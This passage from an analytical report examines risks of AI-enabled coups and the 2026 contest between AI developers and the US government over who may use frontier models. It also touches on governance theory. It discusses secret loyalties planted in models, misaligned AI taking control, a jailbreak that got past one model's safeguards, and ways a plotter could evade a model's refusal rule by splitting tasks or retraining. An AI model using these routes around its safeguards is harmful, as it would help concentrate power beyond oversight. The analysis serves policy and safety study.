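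The estimate is conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, arriving this century. It is also conditional on developers solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Solving alignment makes a human plot to seize power easier, because a plotter no longer has to worry that the AI will pursue goals of its own.

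To get the figures, nonplus put a number of smaller guesses into a simple model and combined the results with broader gut estimates. The model can help keep the guesses consistent with one another, but it can't make them accurate, and nonplus gives wide ranges around them.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for this smaller share is that the company's own government can notice the company's growing power and step in.

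A reader who thinks there is only a 50% chance that both conditions hold, but accepts everything else, would put the chance of this whole sequence at about 11.5%. The cases where they don't both hold are not necessarily safe. If alignment fails, the AI systems themselves might take control, and a plotter who had put them in charge of an army would have made that easier.

A dictator and an inner circle fall below the cut-off of 25 people, but a ruling party whose few hundred senior members actually share power does not, even if everyone else in the country has no say.

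### Who could stop whom

Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) distinguishes three ways to seize power. Plotters could stage a coup by subverting the existing military, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Each suits people who start with different resources.

The leader of an AI company has models and engineers but no army and no legal authority to govern. A government can arrest the leader, seize the servers or order the company to shut a model down. In June 2026 a single order from Washington made Anthropic cut off everyone who used two of its models. A cloud provider could also disconnect the company, and its own staff could refuse to help or tell the police. But all these people would have to notice an attempt to seize power in time. A company might hide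 how capable its newest model is, or sell the government the systems that officials would use to look for a plot.

80,000 Hours illustrates this last possibility with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The US government then puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex and its merger partner filter nearly all the information that officials and the public receive. The executives could openly take over the council but don't need to. The story shows how a government that still has the power to stop a company could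 become unable to tell when to use it. It is deliberately stylised, and it assumes that everyone else keeps trusting Apex's systems for years.

A head of government, by contrast, has soldiers and legal authority but usually no frontier model. In a democracy, a leader would have to buy access or force a developer to provide it. The developer could refuse, although a government has many ways to put pressure on a company. Courts and the legislature could declare the leader's orders illegal, and soldiers and officials could refuse to carry them out. Loyal AI would replace these soldiers and officials, so their ability to stop a coup depends on how many of their jobs people still do.

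In an autocracy, most of these checks are already weak. A ruler who controls the courts and the developers does not need a coup at home, and the serious obstacles he faces are foreign governments with their own armies and AI. This helps explain why an autocracy can be among the largest routes in nonplus's estimates without anyone overthrowing a government.

An alliance between a head of government and a company leader removes both the government's motive to stop the company and the company's motive to refuse the government. It also combines the government's legal powers with the company's AI. Courts, the legislature, rival developers, foreign states and the pair's own subordinates could still resist, but the allies could use the legal powers against rival developers and the AI to replace subordinates. The allies would have good reason to distrust each other. The head of government could not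 be sure that the AI had no secret loyalty to its maker, and the company leader would become dispensable once the government had a working copy. This distrust might wreck some plots, while in others one partner would probably remove the other eventually.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company could, according to Obsolete's critical article *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He suggested some kind of joint governance by several democratically elected governments. His comparison holds once a government or company has both the AI and an army. But a head of government already commands an army, which is a large part of why nonplus considers a company leader acting alone the less likely threat.

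Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours that power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. In her scenario, Americans keep voting, and the candidate who offers them the best material benefits wins, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. It would be hard to say who should step in, because no one would have halted an election or sent tanks into the capital.

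### Four doubts about the scenario

Competition is the most familiar reason to expect that nobody will get exclusive access. Naam's *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) says that several competing developers of closed models are much less risky than one, and that open-weight models further reduce the danger of monopoly. The small leads seen so far support this view, and people who work in the field also seem to expect fairly small leads. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked an audience of about a hundred people, about 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its AI research would be. The typical answer was about three months.

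A three-month lead might be substantial at that point. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the leader's AI could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rivals' could. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would let it complete tasks 8 times as long. Kokotajlo also asked how much of its lead the company would give up to develop more safely, and the typical answer was only a third, or about one month. A show of hands is weak evidence for either estimate. Competition also gives little protection against a head of government, who could put pressure on every domestic developer at once.

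Sceptics can also point out that states already have tanks, prisons and in some cases nuclear weapons, while an AI company has no armed force, and brilliant strategy can't replace one. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company leader could seize power alone, and nonplus's lower figure for those routes reflects something similar. But a plotter would try to take control of the state's weapons, by hacking them or through secret loyalties, instead of matching them. That can only work on weapons that software controls. An army in which people carry the rifles and check the orders is much harder to take over, so the objection weakens as armies automate. It has little force in the case of a head of government, who already commands the state's weapons.

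One objection is that armies and ministries adopt new technology slowly. They buy equipment over many years, and they have good reason to keep people in charge of lethal machines. 80,000 Hours hopes militaries will be careful, but warns that rivalry between great powers could push them to deploy autonomous systems in a hurry. Slow adoption can also help someone plotting to seize power, if the institutions meant to stop them are the slow ones. Hadshar says checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and she doubts they will carry over to AI speeds. A court without AI that takes months to hear a case may face a leader whose AI systems can reorganise a ministry in a week. It is safest if the army automates slowly and the courts, legislature and auditors automate quickly, but nothing guarantees that this will happen.

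The last doubt is that AI able to outwit a whole government may be decades away or may never exist. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would automate all occupations by 2116. The gap of nearly seventy years between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that the researchers had no firm view. Self-improving AI might also stall, which would let the leader's rivals catch up.

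Without superintelligence, it is implausible that anyone could seize power by outwitting everyone else or gain control over the whole world's future. An elected leader who wants to entrench himself would need much less capable AI. If AI systems could watch opponents and do the work of half the police and civil service, he would still need people to cooperate, but he could keep the more loyal half and dismiss the rest. This danger is therefore more likely than a global takeover, and it threatens a particular country more than humanity as a whole.

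### Safeguards and their limits

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends measures against each risk factor. To prevent exclusive access, developers should share frontier systems with several independent bodies, and governments should oversee frontier projects more closely. To make secret loyalties less useful, developers should let others audit their models, and governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three unconnected developers each supplied a third of an army's drones, a plotter inside one of them could take direct control of at most a third of the drones.

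Sharing a model conflicts with the security reasons for limiting access, but a developer can share it without publishing it. The developer could give the model to a legislature's investigators or a court's technical staff under the same vetting it uses for bank security teams. Naam wants developers to use their AI systems to check one another's, so that capable systems would help search for hidden loyalties. Those systems would need real access to the model under examination, which a developer may be reluctant to give a competitor.

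80,000 Hours considers audits and stronger internal security among the more practical measures. Such security protects a model from the company's own staff as well as from thieves, for example by preventing anyone from secretly changing how it is trained. The profile also warns that people in authority could remove a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. Rules that a chief executive can waive therefore do little to constrain that executive.

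Developers can also train the model to refuse to help with seizures of power. Anthropic included such a rule in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Claude must never help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is that illegitimate seizures of power used to need the cooperation of many people, some of whom would refuse. If AI takes over their work, its refusal can replace theirs. The constitution's criteria for legitimacy are how someone gains power (by fair elections, say, or by fraud), whether courts and a free press can still hold that person to account, and how openly the person acts.

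Such a rule could stop an ambitious official who has access to the standard model but cannot retrain it. It is much weaker against people who control the training. Anthropic states that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The models most useful in a coup could well be specialised, such as one adapted for military planning. A leader of any developer could also order a version without the rule, and a thief or government with the weights could retrain the model to remove the refusal.

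A plotter who relies on a thousand soldiers has to worry that each of them might refuse, but a thousand copies of one model have the same training and will tend to make the same decision. The calculation with 1,000 recruits therefore does not apply to them. If the rule against helping holds, it could stop the whole plot at once, but if someone finds a wording that gets around it, most of the copies may comply.

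Even a model that follows the rule may not recognise a coup. A plotter can divide the work into ordinary tasks, such as drafting a staff rota, mapping a capital's power supply or writing a speech about public order, and give each to a separate copy of the model. People can also honestly disagree about who is the legitimate leader. If two candidates both claim to have won an election, a model that refuses to help either may leave the lawful winner unable to act, but choosing one would make it a political actor. Training the model to be more suspicious would catch more plots but also obstruct more lawful emergency measures.

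Contracts offer some of the same protection. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Defense Department contracts forbid using its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, all of which a leader planning a coup might want to do. But the terms bind only the customer, and they help only if OpenAI can detect a breach and is willing to act on it. If a head of government and a company leader were working together, neither would enforce the contract against the other.

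Unless outside evaluators can check, the public also has to take a developer's word for what its strongest internal model will refuse to do. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supports annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. An annual audit might find a secret loyalty that a developer had built into its models over several years, but it could easily miss a plot that took three months.

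## Who decided on access in 2026: companies and the United States government

AI-enabled coups remain hypothetical, but in 2026 companies and the US government openly contested the more ordinary power to decide who could use a new model. The companies held this power in April, but by the end of June the government had overruled Anthropic with a legal order and OpenAI with a request.

### The companies choose their partners

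On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It had used Mythos to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, most of them large technology companies, which would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered free use worth up to $100 million. The named partners included Google, which develops rival models, but not OpenAI.

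Anthropic selected the organisations itself. It described the kind it wanted but announced no appeals process for those it left out. It suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be best placed to continue the work.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

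The criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while few organisations hold a dangerous tool, but it favours organisations that are already large. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of that number.

OpenAI presented its own programme as more open. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* reported in May that the company had earlier written that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Instead, OpenAI verified applicants, and it had admitted thousands of individuals and organisations to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. A small security firm had a much better chance of being admitted to this scheme than of being invited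 by Anthropic. But OpenAI set the criteria and decided who met them, and it reserved its most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests.

The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's Dario Amodei came to Washington in April and in effect told officials he had created a cyber weapon. O'Brien reports that Sacks thought this had made everyone very worried, though he conceded there was some truth in what Amodei said.

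### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government access before Anthropic's partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

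*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, sets out a procedure that begins with a classified test of a model's cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether the result makes the model a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. This period comes before even a limited release such as Glasswing. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners.

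The government had a reasonable case for getting access first. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a ministry or a power grid, officials need time to repair them before many other people can look for them. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small bank might benefit more from this than from Anthropic's criterion of 100 million people.

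However, the NSA has interests of its own. Leicht had imagined that it would want to know which of the software flaws it keeps secret a new model could find, and the order lets the agency decide which models the government should examine. Nobody has shown that the NSA misused this role, but the test is classified, so an outsider would have difficulty finding out.

The procedure is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. But both the draft Trump shelved in May and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing. The Miami Herald reports that officials had also considered a 90-day preview. The order gives no one a legal right to enforce it against the government, so a company that objects to how officials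 apply it has to rely on some other law.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

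Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone that day because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A payment card does not show its owner's citizenship, and the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer in Ohio, as well as those abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

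The export controls bypassed the voluntary procedure that Trump had approved ten days earlier. The order's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and Lutnick used other powers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) judged that he had in effect created a licensing regime that could eventually reach other developers.

The letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). RUSI quotes a general justification about technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". The administration feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, that is, bypass their safeguards with unusual requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it was particularly worried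 about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

The alarm began after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, got past Fable's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It tested eight other models on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company also said that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models.

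Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's action had a factual basis.

Even if Anthropic was right about the demonstration, the government had a broader argument. Only safeguards separated Fable from Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic acknowledged that perfect protection against jailbreaks is probably impossible and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An official who took these statements seriously could reasonably doubt that the public should have Fable at all. Anthropic answered that monitoring and several layers of defence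 made a successful attack difficult and likely to be caught, which reduced the risk to roughly that of models already on the market. This comparison depends on how much risk the existing models pose, which the two sides had no agreed way to measure.

Before the order, the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). If the report is correct, other developers had just seen that refusing a request from the administration could lead to an order.

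### GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, soon asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 initially only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

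OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. It said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but that uncertainty about unforeseen risks justified a phased release. It also said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI did not think the process was quite optimal. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest model, with no law, process or oversight.

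OpenAI could legally have refused. But the government had taken a rival's models off the market two weeks earlier, and OpenAI was about to launch an expensive new product, so it had good reason to avoid the same treatment. Pettit counts a credible threat as interference. Officials may never have threatened OpenAI, and perhaps they did not need to after their action against its rival.

On the same day, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Although Fable was the safer product, it stayed offline, probably because officials could check a list of a hundred organisations but not Fable's users. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

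| Model | Restriction began | First permitted users | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | None before general release | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | More than 100 US organisations, 26 June | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, at launch | About 20 customers, 26 June | 9 July |

A single safety filter ended the standoff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic trained the filter to recognise the technique in the Amazon report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right that the blocked work was routine and defensive, the filter made programming somewhat less convenient and added very little security.

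The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI, examined the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, they thought well of the safeguards Anthropic already had when the department imposed the controls. The researchers may have judged the safeguards entirely on their merits, but they lack the independence of a court or an outside auditor, because CAISI is part of that department and the Commerce Secretary answers to the president. The public knows their opinion mainly from the company they were testing.

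Lutnick's letter set conditions, according to Sobhan's report on a copy that Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. The second ground is very broad because circumstances in AI change every month.

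Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. The company would give designated government partners earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, reserve computing power for official research, and show officials its threat reports before publishing them. Some of these commitments extended nearly two years of cooperation. Anthropic might have offered the rest anyway, but it did so while the government still controlled whether it could sell its best product.

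### CNBC's report and the official denial

In July the dispute moved from particular models to the lists of partners. Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported on 17 July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had taken new steps to decide which companies and other bodies could use future frontier models. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC's reporting described a new programme called Gold Eagle, under which developers would need Washington's approval before they included partners in a launch. This would have put in doubt whether the companies could keep running Glasswing and Daybreak as they had.

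A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve releases, that companies dealt with the government voluntarily, and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, contrasted this denial with the account of CNBC's sources.

The June order is compatible with both the official's claim that the companies make the decisions and the sources' claim that the companies need Washington's agreement. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. CNBC also reported that the White House had launched such a clearinghouse that week. The order does not let the clearinghouse choose who may use a model. Under a separate part of the order, developers who want to take part choose trusted partners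 together with officials. A company that joined could then find it hard to give access to a partner whom officials opposed.

In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved, which supports the sources. The approved list lasted only 13 days before the general release on 9 July, which supports the denial, at least in part. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, so the practice was spreading to developers that had not had a public dispute.

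Trump's supporters disagreed about whether this was wise. Sacks warned that the country would depart from its strategy of encouraging innovation "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July he called the performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3 "concerning" and wrote that this was how America would lose the AI race. Restrictions that slow American developers do not protect anyone from a Chinese model of similar ability. They may still be worthwhile if an American model is well ahead in a dangerous skill, even if only for a few months.

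### A secret list

The administration reviewed its voluntary framework with the large AI companies on 4 August. The companies accepted it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were. According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy baffling and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate the most important technology in the world.

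There are good reasons to keep the details of the NSA's tests secret. An attacker who knew exactly which skills the agency tests could learn what it fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not apply to the procedure for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital group needs to know which form to fill in, what security it must have and how long a decision takes, and publishing this information would not help anyone attack a computer.

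In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reported widespread confusion about it. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A large company that has seen the test can prepare its next model for it more easily than a start-up that has to guess what the test involves.

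The developers kept expanding their own programmes during these months. On 10 August, OpenAI extended Daybreak to security firms and consultancies, including IBM, Accenture and KPMG. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lets these firms use its cyber models to protect their customers but not pass the models on. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that some of them also got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer risky tasks. A company without OpenAI's approval can now benefit from the models by hiring an approved firm. This helps companies without security experts, but it makes them depend on the firm they hire as well as on OpenAI.

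ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic offered the model's cyber capabilities through security companies and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source software maintainers. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its three-tier verification programme and, much like OpenAI, replaced invitations with applications.

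In April, Anthropic drew up the Glasswing list itself. Six months later, the government had gained, without a statute, a regular role in Anthropic's most sensitive decisions about access by helping to review applicants for the highest tier.

### Customers and governments abroad

The June order showed users outside the United States how suddenly they could lose access. They lost Fable for almost three weeks, and their own governments had no say in the decision. Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to do this a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. The damage was limited, however, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and foreigners got Fable back at the same time as Americans.

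The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Mythos 5, the less restricted model, remained limited to selected US organisations after the controls ended. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to widen access to more American and foreign members of Glasswing. In early June it had been adding foreign partners on its own criteria, but by July it was discussing them with Washington. Axios reported that the administration was meanwhile criticising Europe for not having a robust AI industry of its own.

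Foreign leaders had a chance to object at the G7 summit in June, but RUSI reports that their meeting with Trump and the AI companies produced nothing conclusive and that they did not discuss the directive. Lutnick led meetings alongside the summit about wider access to advanced models, and President Macron of France met Amodei. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a lot of talk at the summit about "tech sovereignty", but noted that foreign leaders also knew they could not rely only on homegrown AI.

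Several governments were already looking for alternatives to American models. RUSI lists a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a plan by British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Latin America and Southeast Asia have their own regional language models, Latam-GPT and SEA-LION respectively. Such projects might be useful in local languages without coming close to Mythos in cybersecurity, so they reduce dependence on American developers only for some purposes.

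Chinese developers may gain more. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI sees an opportunity for Chinese soft power. Singapore's example suggests that price and the freedom to adapt a model matter to these customers, so American policy probably only partly explains their choices.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

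RUSI describes the year's events as the "securitisation" of access to AI. Securitisation means treating an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and leaves decisions to fewer people, outside ordinary politics. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials, but objects that a small group now decides who may use the models, on terms outsiders cannot see.

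The first consequence RUSI identifies is fragmentation. Each developer and government arranges access differently, without shared criteria or a common way to challenge a decision. Some security researchers told RUSI they did not fully understand what kind of access a developer had given them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. The confusion over trusted partners came after RUSI's analysis and fits it well.

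RUSI calls the second consequence exclusion and says it falls on every country other than the United States. This fairly describes the directive's wording but is too simple for 2026 as a whole. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries before the directive, and many American companies could not get Mythos either. Organizations were excluded for being small or unknown as well as for their nationality.

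The third is capture, by which RUSI means that a government can shape what a company sells. A developer that negotiates alone has little power to refuse, especially once the government has labelled it a risk, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in an earlier dispute over military uses of its models. Developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate, since giving officials early access can lead to government contracts. RUSI thinks a shared standard would help developers resist, because the government could not press them one at a time.

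Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a standard for jailbreaks in June. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June. But the companies would be writing the standard used to judge their own products, and no law requires the government to follow it.

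Stan's concern that the government's rules benefit the largest companies is almost the opposite of RUSI's fear that the government will control the companies. Both can happen at once. A developer may resent the preview and still gain from it if the preview burdens a smaller rival more.

By December, the administration and the companies were working on how developers supervise their own models. On 3 December, officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had all signed a White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House's announced milestones do not cover who may use a model or how a trusted partner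 gets on the list.

### Security and political motives

People who suspect a political motive can point to the history between the administration and Anthropic. Amodei resisted several of the administration's demands, unlike other prominent technology executives, and RUSI thinks the government singled out Anthropic as a public example of what it could do. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of the government switching off its models again, could have hurt the sale.

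When the controls ended, Lutnick added to the suspicion by writing on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only that the model no longer endangered national security. But his words could also describe a model that favours the policies of whoever is in office, which would be a much more serious demand.

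The publicly disclosed changes support the first reading. Anthropic added a filter against one hacking technique and promised more testing and cooperation on security. Neither Lutnick's conditions nor Anthropic's commitments mention the model's political opinions, its answers about the president or the politics of its customers. The government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute. It did not restrict Anthropic's other models, though it could have done the company far more damage if it had wanted to punish it.

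The evidence of political use is stronger abroad than at home. According to Axios, the administration expected allies to be useful in return for access. Governments have long attached similar conditions to weapons sales and trade. Such conditions are a way to gain influence over other states, but there is no public evidence that the administration used access to AI to control what Americans may say or whom they may vote for.

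Officials have published little about their decisions on access. They did not name the roughly 20 customers they approved for GPT-5.6 and have not explained how they choose trusted partners. If they turned down a company because its owner had criticised the president, outsiders could not tell this from a refusal on security grounds.

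## Setting norms and enforcing them

When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it made the rule, decided that the models fell under it, imposed the restriction and later judged whether Anthropic had done enough to have it lifted. In most legal systems separate bodies do these jobs, and each can stop the others from going too far.

### Five tasks

Controlling what people do involves five tasks:

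1. writing the rule
2. interpreting it, which means deciding how it applies to a particular case
3. detecting breaches
4. punishing breaches or preventing them
5. hearing appeals from people who object to how someone did any of the other four

Writing a rule sets a norm, and detecting and punishing violations enforces it. Interpreting a rule does some of both, because every rule is vague about some cases. A developer that bans "political manipulation" still has to decide whether the ban covers a campaign's fundraising letter, and its answer becomes the rule for everyone who uses its AI to write such letters.

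One body can hold all five tasks, or several can share them:

| Task | Speed limit | Ordinary AI account | Claude at the Pentagon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Legislature | Developer | Anthropic, with the Pentagon's agreement |
| Interpreting | Courts | Developer | Both, or a court if they disagreed |
| Detecting | Police | Developer | The Pentagon |
| Punishing or preventing | Police and courts | Developer | Anthropic, by suing or ending supply |
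| Hearing appeals | Higher court | Developer, if anyone | Courts |

When an AI developer suspects a user of misuse, the company that wrote the rules also investigates and decides the case. It may well treat the user fairly, but it can cut off access without anyone else's agreement. A driver accused of speeding has more protection, because the police can't change the speed limit and a court can throw out their evidence.

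A body with only one task depends on the other bodies. METR can find that a model is dangerous, but it can't stop the developer from releasing it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. Dividing up the tasks therefore protects people only if each body has to respond to what the others find. They also consider the authority to stop AI a mere claim until someone has used or tested it. An appeals process in which no customer has ever won deserves similar doubt.

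A body that both interprets a rule and punishes breaches of it can stretch the wording to cover whatever it dislikes, so it hardly needs the power to write rules. An independent appeal makes this harder, because the enforcer has to persuade someone else that the wording covers the case.

### Hart's rules about rules

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why societies create these jobs. He imagined a small community with only primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do. Its members had no way to settle disagreements about what the rules were, and nobody could deliberately change a rule that had stopped making sense. Nobody had the authority to decide whether someone had broken a rule, so quarrels dragged on and victims took their own revenge.

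Secondary rules, which are rules about the primary ones, repair these defects. A rule of recognition tells people how to identify a valid rule, for example by checking whether parliament passed it. Rules of change give someone the power to make, amend and repeal rules. Rules of adjudication give someone the power to decide whether a person has broken a rule, and set the procedure for doing so. Hart added that in most legal systems only judges may order punishment.

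Hart's rules of change cover writing norms, and his rules of adjudication cover interpretation and appeals. He said little about detecting violations. Detection matters more with hosted AI, because the company that writes the usage policy also processes every request.

Hart also distinguished having an obligation from being forced to comply. A bank clerk who hands money to a gunman is forced to do so but has no duty to. In Hart's sense, people have a rule when at least some of them treat it as a standard and criticise one another for breaking it. A customer who follows a usage policy only for fear of losing the account is more like the clerk. Control over access can therefore make people obey without creating a norm, at least at first.

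### Hadfield and Weingast's model of legal order

Most of those who uphold a norm are ordinary people, not officials. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast built a model of legal order in which ordinary people carry out the punishment. For most of human history there were no police, and groups kept order by criticising wrongdoers, refusing to trade with them or driving them out.

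A small example shows how the model works. Suppose a merchant can gain 10 by cheating a customer. He has two customers, and loses 6 for each one who stops buying from him. Then:

*cheating pays if gain > number of customers who boycott × loss per boycott*

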